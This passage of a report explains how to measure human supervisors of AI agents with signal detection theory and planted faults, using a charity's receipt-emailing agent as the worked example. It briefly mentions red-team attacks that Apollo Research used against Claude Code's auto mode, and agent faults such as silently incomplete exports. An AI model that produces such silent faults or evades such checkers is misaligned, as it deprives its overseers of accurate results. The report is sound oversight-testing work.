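The table shows what would happen if the manager's sensitivity stayed at 1.28 but the criterion changed.

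| Criterion | Faulty results rejected (of 20) | Sound results rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 21 | 74% |
| 0.64 | 10 | 8 | 82% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 3 | 83% |

The share of correct decisions is highest in the last row, where the manager misses the most faults. Because most results are sound, a manager who approved everything would be right 80 per cent of the time. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) makes a similar point with two people who take a memory test. One gets 84 per cent of the answers right and the other 74 per cent, but both have a sensitivity of about 2.

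Wixted also stresses that a test has to include both faulty and sound items, since rejecting everything would catch every fault. Readers cannot calculate the sensitivity of the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study, because Anthropic did not publish their false-alarm rate. The sensitivity formula fails if a rate is 0 or 100 per cent, which often happens in small tests. A standard correction replaces 0 with 0.5 ÷ *n* and 100 per cent with 1 − 0.5 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of items of that kind. A manager who caught all 20 faults would get a detection rate of 97.5 per cent.

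Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this theory suits the oversight of AI because it helps explain why people miss errors. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. However, the organisation has to choose a standard of fairness before it can count how many unfair outputs supervisors detect, because supervisors with different standards would disagree about which outputs are unfair.

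Low sensitivity and a high criterion call for different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists reasons why people don't notice evidence of a fault, including badly designed interfaces, too little time and a lack of attention, motivation or training. Fixing these problems should raise sensitivity. More training in reading donors' notes won't help if the manager recognises faults but hesitates to hold up a batch of receipts. In that case, permission to delay the batch might lower the criterion.

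The calculation also applies to the approval prompts that Hossain and colleagues compared. By their published rates, sensitivity was about 1.3 with the plain prompt and 1.8 with the most informative one, while the criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. The informative prompt seems to have made people better at recognising unsafe requests and more willing to refuse them, although with 20 people per prompt neither change is certain. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, by contrast, people who distrusted 13 per cent of sound plans and the same share of faulty ones had a sensitivity of zero.

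### When the usual formula misleads

The formula for sensitivity assumes that faulty results vary in suspiciousness as much as sound ones do. This may be wrong, because some faults are obvious and others nearly invisible. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested the assumption with 31 airport screeners, who judged 128 images of bags, half containing a prohibited item. When the screeners were told to reject bags more readily, their sensitivity appeared to fall, although only their threshold should have changed.

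An alternative measure that allows for the wider variation stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the standard deviation for sound items divided by that for faulty items. After a second experiment with 124 screeners, the researchers recommended setting *s* to 0.5 and reporting this measure alongside the usual one when there isn't enough data to estimate *s*.

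The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that, after training, the charity's manager rejects 14 of 20 faulty results and 20 of 80 sound ones. The usual sensitivity falls from 1.28 to 1.20, which suggests that the training did slight harm, but the alternative rises from 0.81 to 1.09, which suggests that it helped. Nobody appears to have established the right value of *s* for people who check language agents, so a report on such a test should always include the detection and false-alarm rates.

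### Twenty faults are too few

Ten catches out of 20 faults give only a rough estimate of the manager's detection rate. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 30 to 70 per cent, so the manager may miss fewer than a third of faults or more than two-thirds. The interval for sensitivity is also wide, from roughly 0.6 to 1.9.

| Planted faults, half of them caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
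|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70% |
| 50 | 37–63% |
| 100 | 40–60% |
| 400 | 45–55% |

A small organisation will seldom get beyond the first row of the table for any one supervisor. It can combine results from several supervisors to learn how well the process works, but the interval will be somewhat wider than the table shows because decisions made by the same person tend to be similar. Twenty faults are enough to identify a supervisor who catches almost nothing, but not to tell whether someone who caught 12 is better than someone who caught 9.

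### Guns that aren't in the bag

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for years. A screener might never see a real bomb, so many airports use *threat image projection*, software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the images of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener spots each one, then shows them the result. Under a European Union rule, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

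The planted images don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from one European airport. The screeners considered 34 per cent unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners rated 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray as unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of the images of bags.

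Screeners at the airport detected 88 per cent of the planted threats. The researchers think this figure probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would detect, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. They consider the scores more useful for comparing screeners, since people who do well on planted images also do better in a separate certification test.

The testing also changes the screeners' behaviour, partly on purpose. Planted threats make targets less rare, which counteracts the prevalence effect, and the feedback may improve motivation. The 88 per cent figure therefore applies to screeners who expect to see a planted gun, and their detection rate would probably fall if the airport switched the software off. Testing may also lead screeners to look for signs of a pasted image instead of signs of a weapon.

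A charity could make the same mistakes. Its manager could easily recognize a planted donor called "Test Person" as fake. And if the treasurer announced a week of testing, the result would only show how the manager works during that week. Planting occasional faults throughout the year is safer because the manager is then always working under test conditions.

### Planting faults in the charity's work

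The treasurer should run the test, because the manager would recognise faults they had planted themselves. Before it starts, the treasurer tells the manager that some results will contain planted faults, and explains what the charity will record and who will see it. The manager agrees to this without learning when the faults will come or what they will be. The treasurer should also promise not to use the scores for discipline, which a test with 20 faults couldn't justify anyway.

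The faults should come from agents' real mistakes and range from easy to hard. Their difficulty is hard to predict. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some silent faults were far harder to repair than others, a difference the pilot tests had not revealed. So the treasurer should use several kinds of fault and report each separately.

| Planted fault | What the treasurer changes | What counts as a repair |
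|---|---|---|
| Missed objection | Puts a donor who asked for no email back on the recipient list | The manager removes the donor and rechecks the other notes |
| Incomplete export | Deletes the last 100 donations and adjusts the totals to match | The new export matches the database's count |
| Split records | Gives one donor two receipts, each for half the total | The donor has one correct receipt |

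The trace and closing report have to be consistent with the planted fault. If the treasurer deletes 100 donations but the report still gives the old total, the manager may catch an inconsistency that the agent's own mistake would not have produced.

Nothing harmful should happen if the manager approves a planted fault. The treasurer can use a copy of the database and a mail server that delivers nothing, or hold every message until after the manager's decision. The manager should learn soon after each decision whether there was a planted fault, both for the feedback and so that nobody apologises to a donor for an email that was never sent.

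Faults should also be about as rare as they are in ordinary work, which makes the test slow. At one planted fault in 50 results, planting 20 faults takes 1,000 results, or five months of the charity's work. If the treasurer plants one in five instead, the test takes about two weeks, but the manager will probably look harder than usual. A reasonable compromise is to start with the quick test, to see whether the manager catches hardly anything even under favourable conditions, and then continue at a realistic rate. The faults should fall on different days and at different points in a working session, because a test that uses only the first ten minutes of the morning can't detect fatigue.

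The stakes of real work are harder to reproduce in a test than the rarity of faults. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt unimportant and so didn't seem worth much effort. Planting faults in real work avoids this problem as long as the manager can't tell which results are part of the test.

Finally, the treasurer scores what happens after a rejection. Suppose the manager repairs only 8 of the 10 faults they catch, and spoils 2 of the 8 sound results they wrongly reject:

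wrong results left = faults missed + faults caught but not repaired + sound results spoiled = 10 + 2 + 2 = 14

The manager caught half of the faults but reduced the number of wrong results by only 30 per cent, from 20 to 14.

Mitchell and colleagues call planted items *canaries* and suggest that a supervisor who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. A single miss is weak evidence of a problem, but a break takes little time. They also recommend testing the agent in a similar way, for instance by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that the file is missing.

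The treasurer has to keep inventing new faults, or the manager could pass the test by remembering old ones. Automated checkers also need to be tested on new faults. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's auto mode, it showed Anthropic some successful attacks and later retested the improved version on others that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

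### Comparing the supervised system with the alternatives

A planted-fault test measures how well the manager checks, but not whether the charity should be using this arrangement. To find out, the treasurer has to compare the arrangement with the agent alone, the manager alone and an automated checker. The comparison has to use ordinary jobs whose right answers somebody has worked out independently, because the result depends on how many mistakes the agent makes by itself.

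An invented set of results for 100 receipts shows why every comparison matters.

| Arrangement | Wrong receipts | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 | None |
| Agent, with the manager checking everything | 14 | 3 hours |
| Agent, with the manager checking only what an automated checker flags | 11 | 1 hour |
| Manager alone | 6 | 9 hours |

The third row shows that the manager's checking takes three times as long as the alternative and leaves more errors. The treasurer would miss this by comparing only the first two rows, which make the checking look worthwhile. The fourth row shows how much accuracy the charity gives up to save the manager's time.

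The best-known evidence on such comparisons is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. Both results can be true because an AI that outperforms people can improve their work, while their mistakes can make the combined result worse than the AI's work alone.

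*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research group, covers many more results and finds the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.52). Most of the comparisons did not test the AI alone, so they could not show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done without them.

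The results behind these averages vary widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the 2024 findings as showing that combinations tended to lose when making decisions and gain when creating something. They usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better than the people, but beat both if the people were better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, and neither synthesis specifically measured how well people supervise agents that act for them. An average score also gives little weight to rare disasters. A supervisor who spoils a few good receipts but stops the agent from deleting the donor database may well be worth having. Still, adding a person doesn't necessarily make a system more accurate, especially once the system does the job better than the person.

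*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that people and AI did somewhat better together when the people learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly. If the effect is real, planted faults could improve supervision as well as measure it, because they would give supervisors feedback that ordinary work seldom provides.

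### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. An agent that emails tax receipts would probably not count as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to design it so that the people overseeing it can watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

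The organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that when a system identifies people from biometric data such as faces, nobody may act on a match until two people have independently verified it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate. Independence matters because two-person crews in the flight simulator missed as much as people working alone.

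These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify how a provider should make people aware of automation bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy a narrow reading, but awareness alone may not reduce the bias. The paper argues that Article 14 should require measures that make automation bias less likely. It also warns that providers may design systems that encourage people to reject too many results. In signal detection terms, this would lower the criterion without raising sensitivity. In the example with 100 results, moving the criterion from 0.64 to 0 would catch 5 more faults but reject 13 more sound results. That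 may be a good trade-off for a medical scanner but a bad one for a system that awards urgently needed benefits.

EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent a system from producing wrong or harmful results. Yet Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, no limit on false alarms and no test for human overseers. Technical standards could add these, but an organisation can already run a planted-fault test and report the detection and false-alarm rates, along with the number of faults and how often they appeared. EU airport rules are stricter on this point, because a screener who misses too many planted guns must stop screening bags until they have retrained.
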